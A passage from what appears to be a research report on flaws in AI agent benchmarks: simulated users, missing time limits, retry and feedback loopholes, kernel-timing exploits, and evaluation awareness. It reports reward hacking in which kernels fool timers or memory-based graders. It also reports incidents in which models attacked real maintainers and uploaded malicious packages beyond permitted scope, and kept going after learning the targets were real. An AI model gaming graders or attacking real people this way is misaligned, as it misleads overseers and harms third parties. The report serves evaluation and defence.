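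Testing on live sites doesn't prevent exploits either. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, examined WebVoyager, a benchmark on 15 live websites where developers had reported success rates of almost 90%. They built an agent that only searched Google, opened a result and checked whether the answer was there. It still solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks.

A self-hosted copy would have blocked this shortcut, because Google can't find pages that exist only on a laboratory's machines. The shortcut also works in deployment, but it doesn't show that an agent can operate a website, which most readers would assume a WebVoyager score measures.

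Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The search agent solved 22% of a sample of these, including nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones. When the team tested full web agents, they gave each a starting page and told it not to use Google. The best, OpenAI's Operator, reached 61%. Both benchmarks use live sites, so the drop from almost 90% on WebVoyager doesn't measure the effect of copying websites. It reflects harder tasks and stricter grading. Xue and colleagues graded by hand and found that WebVoyager's automatic judge often disagreed with people.

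Later in 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested other combinations of model and harness on the same tasks. GPT-5 scored highest, at 42.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% with one harness, in a run that cost $1,577, and 36.7% with another, in a run that cost only $246. None of these results shows what current models can do on live sites.

Even Online-Mind2Web simplifies the web. It excludes sites with strong bot protection because agents could not complete tasks there, so an agent's score doesn't measure how often sites would block it in ordinary use.

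Changes to live sites also make tasks unfairly hard. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from an older benchmark and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated solutions. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem in OSWorld, where 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had broken. In one, the grader marked correct actions as wrong because it looked for a page element that the website had removed. These faults lowered a leading agent's measured score in the Chrome section by 28 percentage points.

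Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark is released, while Xue and colleagues want to test agents on live sites and replace tasks as they expire. A frozen copy is better for comparing this year's models with last year's. To find out whether an agent can book a table tomorrow, evaluators need live sites and must keep checking that the tasks still work.

### Simulated customers

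τ-bench and its successors have a language model play the customer. Two studies from 2026 replaced the model with people and kept the tools and the automatic grader. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. It passed 63.6% of the time with people. With most general-purpose models as customers it did better, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

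The simulated customers were more talkative and more helpful than the real ones. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. A person might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulated customer often gave a full name, an email address and an order number straight away. People also complained more openly when something went wrong.

Most of the 14-point difference therefore comes from difficulty rather than exploits. But helpful customers can also hide a missing safeguard, because an agent that never verifies customers' identities loses no points if every customer is honest and supplies the right details unasked. An auditor can test for this by adding a customer who tries to change somebody else's order. Faulty simulated users can also let an agent pass undeservedly. When Sierra checked the simulated users for τ²-bench, it found some that ended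 the conversation too early or left out part of their instructions. If Emma Kim hung up before the agent had done anything, the database comparison would record a pass.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers can also make tasks harder. They chose 18 retail tasks by how often GPT-4o had passed them in five runs with a simulated customer, taking three at each pass rate from 0% to 100%. With people in the United States, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never passed in simulation, but only 39% of the time on those it had passed in 60% of runs.

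Chance explains part of the first result, since tasks chosen because an agent failed them five times in a row will usually go somewhat better in new runs, even with the same simulator. Chance is a poor explanation for the second result. GPT-4o averaged 67.8% over all the retail tasks with the same simulated customer, so new runs should have raised its score if anything. Over all 18 tasks, the average was 50% with the simulated customer, by design, and 45.2% with Americans. That difference is much smaller than the errors at particular levels of difficulty.

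The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Two laboratories using different simulators could therefore report results about nine points apart for the same agent. With human users, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator's predictions were less accurate for the second group.

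People also disagreed with the automatic grader. Zhou, Sun and colleagues report that participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs that the grader had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. The grader may have been right in some of these cases, since a participant who saw only the conversation could have believed a promise that the agent never kept. But comparing databases doesn't show whether a correct refusal was clear or whether the customer had to ask five times.

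Builders have no easy way to make simulated customers more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers, and four models trained for such roles did worse than most.

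Tests that use typed messages leave out the difficulties of spoken conversation. In Sierra's tests for τ³-bench, voice agents completed 31 to 51% of tasks with clear audio and 26 to 38% with accents, background noise, interruptions and a poor connection. Text agents without extended reasoning completed about 54%. Barres, who works on the benchmark, reports that voice agents have since closed most of the gap with those text agents. A company that plans to use an agent for phone calls should still not rely on a text score.

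Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated customers, which are fast and allow many repeated runs, and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people as the customers. That set should include easy and hard tasks from each domain. The evaluator should report whether the agents rank in the same order both times. The study's participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, so a company with different customers would need to recruit its own participants.

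## Checking what the absence of delay, limits and consequences allows

Sandboxes also lack many of the delays, limits and consequences of real services. In most sandboxes, the environment stays paused while the agent thinks, calls are free and instant, the agent can retry as often as its budget allows, and a reset undoes everything. Of these, repeated attempts are the most likely to create exploits. The paused environment and free calls mostly raise scores by making tasks easier. There is too little evidence to tell how much the absence of irreversible actions matters.

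### A world that waits

In a typical sandbox, nothing changes between the agent's actions, so the agent can reason for ten minutes about an offer that would expire after one minute in deployment. Passing this way isn't an exploit, because the agent still has to do the task, but the score overstates how well it would do at work with deadlines. But *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that an environment that waits for the agent works well for coding and most computer use, where little changes unless the agent acts.

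*ARE* (2025) introduced Meta's Agents Research Environments, a platform for testing agents in a simulated world that keeps changing while they work. An ARE environment consists of simulated apps, a clock and a schedule of events. Some events happen at a fixed time, and others, such as a friend's reply to a message, follow an earlier event after a set interval. The clock keeps running while the model generates text, so an email may arrive or a deadline may pass before the agent acts.

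Gaia2 is a benchmark of 800 scenarios on this platform, plus 320 variants, set on a simulated phone with 12 apps. In one of its time-sensitive tasks, the agent must ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) ran the time-sensitive tasks with and without counting the time the model spends generating. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 8.1% when that time counted and 26.7% when it didn't. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting passed 0% and 34.4%, so it beat Sonnet only when generation time didn't count. When it did count, GPT-5 did worse the more it reasoned, passing 5.2% at the minimal setting, 2.3% at low and 0% at high.

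The cab task also shows that a sandbox without a clock can allow an exploit. If no colleague ever replies, an agent that orders the cab immediately leaves the same records as one that waits three minutes. In deployment, a colleague might answer in the second minute, and two cabs would turn up. Gaia2's grader checks that each action falls within a time window, so an agent that orders too early fails.

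In *GPTNT* (2026), models cooperate to defuse a bomb in a video game, and the bomb's timer runs while they generate text unless the evaluator chooses a paused mode. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three clocks on 50 web and game tasks, such as winning a live auction or steering a snake. The paused clock stops while the model generates, and the wall clock runs in real time. The token clock advances one simulated second for every 64 tokens, so a model that writes 640 tokens before acting loses ten seconds however fast its servers are.

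| Model, high reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

The wall clock is the most realistic for a company that will use the same servers, but its results vary with server load. The token clock is less realistic but more reproducible. Neither drop is an estimate for ordinary office work, because Tang and colleagues chose tasks in which delay decides the outcome. People also had trouble meeting the deadlines. They completed only 7.3% of the web tasks, while GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2%.

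Delay has a much smaller effect in a setting closer to current coding work, where a main agent keeps working while its helpers run. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) found that nine agents completed an average of 26.0% of tasks when the helpers' results arrived one by one and 29.7% when they arrived in batches.

### Free and instant calls

A sandbox usually lets the agent look things up freely. Gaia2 places no penalty on actions that only read data, within a cap of 200 steps per scenario. Froger and colleagues found that models that made more calls also scored higher, which they attribute to more thorough exploration. The higher score is valid if the real service allows as many calls. Otherwise, it overstates how well the agent would do in deployment, though the agent has still done the task.

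Calls without delay, limits or consequences create an exploit when they let an agent succeed without the skill that the task is supposed to test. An agent that should identify a customer from a vague description could instead read every record in the database until one fits. A real company's system might cut the agent off after a few dozen records, and the company's privacy officer would ask why the agent had opened them.

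It is unclear how often this happens or how much rate limits would lower scores. The nearest evidence is about unreliable tool calls. One Gaia2 variant adds random tool failures and distracting events to a subset of the scenarios. GPT-5 (high) passed 35.4% of these, compared with an average of 48.2% over the five ordinary categories, and Claude 4 Sonnet passed 27.7%, compared with 37.6%. Attributing these drops of 10 to 13 points to the additions assumes that the subset is as hard as the full set. The drops also combine the effects of failed calls and distractions, and they don't measure how an agent performs after it has used up its quota.

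An auditor can make a first estimate from existing logs by counting the calls in successful runs. If the real service allows 60 calls a minute and 5% of successful runs exceeded that rate, at most about 5% depended on the missing limit. Some of those agents could probably have succeeded with fewer calls.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose an agent cannot do a task but can guess, and each guess has a 5% chance of being right. The chance of 50 wrong guesses in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so an agent allowed 50 tries without penalty passes about 92% of the time.

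Now suppose that each wrong guess has a 50% chance of locking the account. The agent gets another try only if its guess was wrong (0.95) and the account stayed open (0.5), which has a probability of 0.475. Its total chance of success is

0.05 × (1 + 0.475 + 0.475² + …) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. It gets about two tries on average, so a larger budget would hardly help.

The calculation treats guesses as independent. An agent that works through a list of 20 equally likely answers does even better without a lock, since it is certain to pass within 20 tries. With the lock, its chance is still about 10%.

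The lock lowers the score of a competent agent less. An agent whose attempts each succeed 60% of the time passes almost always with 50 free tries and 75% of the time with the lock. The guesser and the competent agent therefore get nearly the same score with free tries, 92% and almost 100%, while the lock separates them at 10% and 75%. These numbers are illustrative. All the guesses CAISI saw on Cybench failed, so the real chance per guess there was far below 5%.

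#### Graders that return feedback

A grader that accepts intermediate submissions and reports whether each one passed also lets the agent guess repeatedly without penalty. More detailed feedback greatly reduces the number of guesses needed. To find a four-digit code, an agent that learns only "right" or "wrong" may need 10,000 submissions. If the grader also reports which digits are correct, the agent can submit 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888, work out the code from the replies, and submit it on the tenth try at the latest. Similarly, a grader that lists the hidden tests a patch has failed lets the agent adjust the patch to one test at a time.

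Some feedback is available in deployment too, where developers can run a project's own tests and time a program as often as they like. But hidden tests represent situations that nobody checked before release, and users don't report on every draft. Builders can therefore return visible test results whenever the agent asks, but should withhold hidden test results until it has finished. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a similar separation. It studies agents that improve code over many rounds and evaluates the results on held-out tasks. A later section covers METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions.

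Some evaluators also give agents extra tries when they report results, by counting a task as solved if any of several runs succeeded. This is reasonable when the user can tell which result is good, for example by testing five versions of a program, but not when there is only one chance, as when buying a concert ticket. For tasks of the second kind, Tang and colleagues also report the share that a model completes in all three of its runs. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, managed 36% with the wall clock.

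### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent in a sandbox can often repair its own damage before grading. The sandbox reset itself is not an exploit, because the harness normally performs it. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's reservation to find out what the refund would be, then books the same seat again. If the simulated system restores the record exactly, a grader that compares only the final database will not detect the problem. A real airline might have sold the seat in the meantime, and would probably have emailed the customer about the cancellation.

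Builders can penalise such actions without making them irreversible. Gaia2's grader checks every action that changes something against a list of required actions, and the number of each kind must match. The extra cancellation would make the run fail even though the agent had reversed it. This grader matched human labels on 98% of 450 runs. It could be too strict about harmless choices a real worker might make, such as saving a draft before sending it, so builders should decide which extra actions would matter to a customer.

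Gaia2 could measure the effect of delay by running the same tasks with and without it. There seems to be no comparable experiment on lasting consequences. Such an experiment would have to give agents the same tasks with and without an undo function, then compare their scores and the number of risky actions they take. Until that is done, a high score in a sandbox that can be reset is weak evidence that an agent is careful with things it can't restore.

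### When speed is the score

Some benchmarks score an agent by how fast its code runs, so an agent can exploit faults in the timing. The best-documented cases involve kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). In KernelBench, mentioned earlier for its weak correctness tests, the model is given a calculation written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and must write a faster kernel for it. The speedup is the PyTorch version's running time divided by the kernel's, so 2× means the kernel took half as long.

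In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster, but outsiders failed to confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system produced many kernels and built on the best ones, a process that favours anything that lowers the measured time, including mistakes in the measurement.

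Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes an exploit of this kind in which the kernel does nothing. The grader reads the kernel's output from the memory region the reference implementation used, finds the correct answer left there and accepts it.

Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana later reported an average speedup of 3.13× on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49× when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, 2025). Individual kernels had reached false speedups of 50 to 120×. The two averages cover different tasks, so the difference only roughly measures the exploits' effect.

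*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem at the chipmaker Nvidia, where automatic checks flagged 14.5% of the kernels that agents submitted. The table lists the paper's main types of exploit, along with a shortcut from KernelBench.

| Exploit | Why it gains nothing in real use | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel moves its work to a separate queue that the timer doesn't cover. | A program that needs the result still has to wait for it. | Stop the timer only when all queues are empty, or forbid extra queues. |
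| The kernel calculates once during the correctness check and returns the stored result in the timed runs. | Real inputs keep changing. | Use fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses in each run, and repeat the correctness check with new random values. |
| The kernel replaces the function that reports the elapsed time. | The calculation takes as long as before. | Check that the timing functions are unchanged after the run. |
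| The kernel skips steps that the test inputs don't require. | Real inputs do require them. | Test with hidden inputs of other sizes and signs. |

The shortcut in the last row comes from *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others alone, but KernelBench's standard test inputs were never negative. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged, which gave the right answer every time and a speedup of 374×. Zhang and colleagues now also test each kernel with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, which exposes the shortcut.

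They also corrected the reference, PyTorch, which had been running without a faster arithmetic mode that users can switch on with one line of code. With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of that drop came from correcting the reference rather than from blocking exploits. On tasks that chain several operations, the fairer reference lowered the speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden inputs then lowered it only to 0.85×. On single operations, where shortcuts like the ReLU kernel are easier, the hidden inputs alone lowered it from 1.37× to 1.17×.

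Researchers disagree about whether the hidden tests should also vary the input's shape. Lange and colleagues criticise KernelBench for testing a single configuration, because the resulting kernels may not work with other configurations. Zhang and colleagues keep the shape fixed because writing a kernel for one shape is a legitimate way to make it fast. The right choice depends on the deployment, since a company that runs one model with fixed dimensions can use the specialised kernel but the maintainers of a general library can't.

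#### Checking against the hardware

A simple calculation can also show that a speedup is physically impossible. Multiplying two matrices of 4096 by 4096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations (2 × 4096³). Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion such operations a second, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but the processor can do that at the same time, so the minimum is still 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, the kernel or the timer is faulty.

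Lin and colleagues build this limit into the score. A kernel gets 0.5 if it matches a good existing version and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit, and any time below the limit triggers an inspection. If the limit is 50 milliseconds and the existing version takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. The method misses exploits that keep the measured time above the limit. If an exploit made a 90-millisecond kernel appear to take 60, the kernel would look excellent but would not trigger an inspection, so the other defences are still necessary.

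Newer benchmarks also keep the timing where the kernel cannot access it, much as SplitBench does with correct answers. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI framework and measures the time from a separate process, so the measurement includes work on any queue. *CANN Bench* (2026), for Huawei's Ascend processors, rejects a run if the timing functions can no longer be trusted. Such defences can exclude legitimate techniques. Lin and colleagues forbid all extra queues, which engineers sometimes use to make programs faster. They accept this restriction because the large calculations they test seldom benefit from extra queues.

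### Memory, time limits and noise

The machine a sandbox runs on can change a score without any exploit. Segato (2026), in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, describes how Anthropic ran the same model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings. The strictest ended a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, and the most generous had no cap.

| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors |
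|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% |
| No cap | 0.5% |

The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than with the strictest limit. Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and didn't measurably change the success rate. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so some of the gain must have come from approaches that need more memory. In one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing several large data-analysis packages. This works with enough memory, but under a strict limit the installation crashes before they have started on the problem.

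An agent that uses those packages has done the task, and a company with large machines would get the same result. The evaluator should set limits that match the machines the agent will use, and publish them. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, at 1.54 points for five times the memory. Anthropic did not measure time limits, although Segato notes that they may matter similarly. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set resources for version 4.0. It now gives every task eight hours, and leading models rarely run out of time.

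Scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Faulty tasks can have a larger effect. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the agents' ranking.

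Given these figures, a 3-point drop in a stricter rerun may come from a closed loophole, a smaller machine or luck. The machine or luck could therefore explain the losses of 3 to 4 points that Cursor reported for the GPT models on SWE-bench Multilingual, unless they are averages over several runs. Opus 4.8's loss of 14 points on SWE-bench Pro is much larger than these figures would explain. Evaluators can rule out the machine by using the same hardware for both sets of runs, and can reduce the role of luck by repeating each set. They can then check the logs to see whether the lost passes had depended on an exploit.

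Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions so that users can see which changes require new runs. When the first number changes, for example after an adjustment to memory or time, laboratories must run their agents again. When the maintainers only fix a grader that an agent could fool, they change the second number, and laboratories can apply the new grader to their existing runs.

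## How signs of being in a test change what agents do

Simplifications can also affect an agent's behaviour by revealing that it is in a test. Customers with placeholder names, an inbox without old messages or a bug that the model remembers from training may suggest that nothing real depends on the work. An agent that draws this conclusion may act differently than it would in deployment.

Jain describes a case from Cursor's runs on SWE-bench Multilingual. The task came from a 2019 bug report for jq, a command-line tool that extracts and reshapes data. The agent first tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq. The image was newer than the fix, so that copy already included it and the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the fix instead of writing one.

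Jain thinks this awareness pushed the agent towards searching. But the working copy of jq was also clear evidence that a fix existed, and a developer who noticed this at work might sensibly look up the fix too. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by running the task with the newer jq, with the 2019 version, and with the 2019 version plus a sentence in the issue saying that a later release no longer has the bug. The fix would have to be accessible in every run. If the added sentence prompts as much searching as the newer jq, the agent is responding to the news that a fix exists. If only the newer jq prompts searching, the odd environment probably matters. The lower scores in Cursor's stricter rerun can't distinguish between these explanations, because the rerun removed access to the fix rather than the signs of a test.

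### Errors in opposite directions

An agent may notice that its surroundings are artificial (simulation awareness) or that somebody is testing its conduct (evaluation awareness), as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) call them in the AISI report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent that thinks nothing is real may break rules it would respect in deployment, so the test overstates its misconduct. Evaluation awareness can lead the test to understate misconduct instead, because an agent may behave better than usual when it thinks somebody is judging it.

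Suppose an agent can honestly solve 50 of 100 tasks and could pass another 20 with exploits. If it uses the exploits because it thinks nothing in the sandbox is real, it passes 70 tasks, and an evaluator who reads the logs finds misconduct in 20 runs. If it would have worked honestly for a real company, the score is 20 points too high and the safety finding overstates how much it would misbehave in deployment.

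Suppose the agent avoids the exploits because it suspects that somebody is checking. It passes 50 tasks, which accurately reflects its ability, and the evaluator finds no misconduct. At a company where nobody seems to be checking, it might hand over another 20 pieces of work that only look finished.

An evaluator can correct the inflated score by failing every run that used an exploit. Correcting either safety finding is harder, because the evaluator would need to know what the agent would have done without the signs of a test. Suspicion can also distort the score in hacking tests, because an agent that holds back from an attack when it thinks somebody is watching will look less capable than it would be if a criminal used it.

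Good results are therefore hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. This result is reassuring only if the models would have acted the same way in a real laboratory.

### Telling an agent that its target is real

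In the July 2026 AISI incident described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that the attempt caused no real-world harm. The agent called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI did not yet know how far the agent had believed they were.

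In October, AISI published replays of the run by Järviniemi and colleagues, who changed what the agent knew. During long tasks, a harness periodically condenses the agent's earlier work into a summary from which the agent continues. The team took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code and reworded passages that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They ran the agent 25 times with each number of clarifications they tried. A simulator without internet access produced the replies to the agent's actions, so the replays could not harm anyone.

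The attack rate did not fall as the clarifications accumulated, though it should have if the agent had attacked because it thought the maintainer was fictional. With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared an attack.

The clarifications did change the model's answers when the team questioned it directly instead of letting it resume work. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

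The team then added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack, and the agent continued in 3 of 25 runs. Those three runs are worrying, but the drop shows that the agent took notice of the summary. It usually stopped when told not to attack, but not when it learned that the target was a real, unrelated person.

Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three more from Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) also frequently continued the attack even though, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never continued. The mismatch between what models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). An evaluator who asks a model about its situation should therefore try several wordings, and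 shouldn't use the answers to predict what the model will do.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had enabled internet access, so the agent could reach both a simulated network and the real internet in the same test. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic considers the behaviour severe.

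### Anthropic's experiments on its own incidents

A month earlier, Anthropic had assessed four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, it said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic based this on the models' written reasoning, and now says it should not have made such strong claims on that evidence.

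Anthropic then restarted the runs from chosen points with edited evidence. In the most serious incident, where Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package, clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In AISI's replays, even 16 clarifications did not stop the same model. The two teams replayed different incidents, which may explain the difference. An agent may also find it easier to discount statements in a summary than proof it encounters directly.

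Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. As with AISI's prohibition, information about permission changed its behaviour.

A third model, which Anthropic uses only internally, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It stopped its attack as soon as it realised the mistake. But in most of Anthropic's reruns the model carried on attacking, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance, and that run alone doesn't show that the false belief caused the attack.

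### How often models recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also measured how often eight models recognized a simulation, using 100 hacking exercises that gave the models a chance to attack somebody outside the permitted scope. The table compares how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target with how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

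| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Mythos 5 attacked most often but seldom said that its tool results were fake, so the belief that results are fake can't explain the differences between models. That belief could still affect how often a given model attacks. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of attacks and the rate of saying that results were fake both rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but these models also differ in ability and training.

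The low attack rates also need careful interpretation, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly held back due to practical obstacles, such as having no way to open an account, rather than because an attack would be wrong. Opus 4.8 also reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often in a longer test.

Mythos 5 mentioned that the exercise might be testing its conduct in only 2% of runs. When the team asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but evaluators who only search a model's reasoning for such remarks may still underestimate what it can recognise. Anthropic's newer models raised the suspicion much more often than Mythos 5 and attacked far less.

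Models also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Even at that rate, a company that gives an agent thousands of jobs could expect it to treat some of them as simulated.

### Whether recognition causes exploits

Most of the evidence that recognizing a test causes agents to exploit it comes from runs in which the recognition and the exploit occurred together. In June 2026, METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. The reasoning might have led to the cheating, but a model that examines its surroundings closely will also find more loopholes, whether or not it thinks the task is real.

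A stronger test changes the signs of being in a test but leaves the opportunity for the exploit in place. AISI's replays did this for Mythos 5, and the result counts against the idea that the model attacked because it thought its target was fictional. However, the clarifications may not have changed what the model believed while it was working. In the replays with all 16 clarifications, AISI questioned the model after each step, and it became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, although the evidence did not support that claim.

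That pattern suggests that the models may claim nothing is real because they are pursuing the task, rather than the other way around. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They identified 15 invalid arguments in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers also keep such files in their projects. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, though that was the correct year.

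Anthropic found similar evidence when it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the package incident, without the preceding work. The copies were much more likely to realise that the system was real than the agent had been during the run. The model could recognise a real system from the results when it had no unfinished task that depended on the answer.

The evidence is less clear for newer models. In a simulated version of the package incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, and did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. It is also unclear whether their restraint in AISI's exercises comes from better training or from greater suspicion that they are being tested. To find out, an evaluator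 would have to remove whatever prompts the suspicion and see whether the attacks return.

All of these experiments use hacking exercises, in which the agent is told to attack something and it may be unclear which targets are permitted. The jq case would need its own experiment, because an agent that copies a bug fix harms nobody and so might have less reason to hold back, even if it thought the job was real.

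Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important safety evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. This seems right, since models have written the same while attacking real people. But the rate of misconduct in a simulation isn't an estimate of the rate in deployment, and evaluators should publish it with a count of how often the model wrote that it suspected a simulation. A more realistic sandbox can remove real giveaways, such as the repaired copy of jq, but it can't stop a model from treating a developer's ordinary files or the correct date as proof that it is in a simulation.

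## Measuring how much of a score comes from exploits

The checks described so far show which exploits a sandbox allows. To estimate how much those exploits add to a model's score, an evaluator can take five steps:

1. Run an agent that does nothing, to see how many tasks the grader gives away.
2. Run an agent with instructions to cheat, to see how many tasks it can pass without doing them.
3. Review the logs of ordinary runs for exploits.
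4. Close the suspected routes and run the same model on the same tasks again.
5. Report the pass rate together with the solve rate, which counts only passes without an exploit.

The first two steps test the sandbox, so an evaluator needs to repeat them only when the sandbox changes. The evaluator must run the other three for every model, because models differ widely in how often they cheat.

### Agents that don't do the task

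A do-nothing agent submits an empty patch or an empty reply to every task. It should score 0%, except on tasks where the right outcome is to change nothing, such as the τ-bench requests that the airline's policy forbids. If a language model does the grading, the evaluator should also try an agent that sends the same text every time. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites a "null model" of this kind that scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges written answers, by exploiting the judge's prompt template.

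Finding the tasks that a cheating agent can pass takes more effort. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) added an instruction to cheat to 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and ran more than 40,000 attempts, about 21 per task. It found 395 tasks that seemed exploitable and confirmed 331 of them in a more thorough second search. Two later papers report the same number of successful exploit runs, 3,632, but different numbers of exploitable tasks, with 409 in Zeng and colleagues and 323 in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026). If all three describe the same audit, the exploitable share is between 17% and 22%, depending on the count.

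Evaluators can also use a cheating agent to test whether a repair worked. In the hacker-fixer loop, one agent attacks the grader and another repairs it. On KernelBench, the loop reduced the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0%, and honest agents passed as often as before. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%, so a method that secures one benchmark may not secure another.

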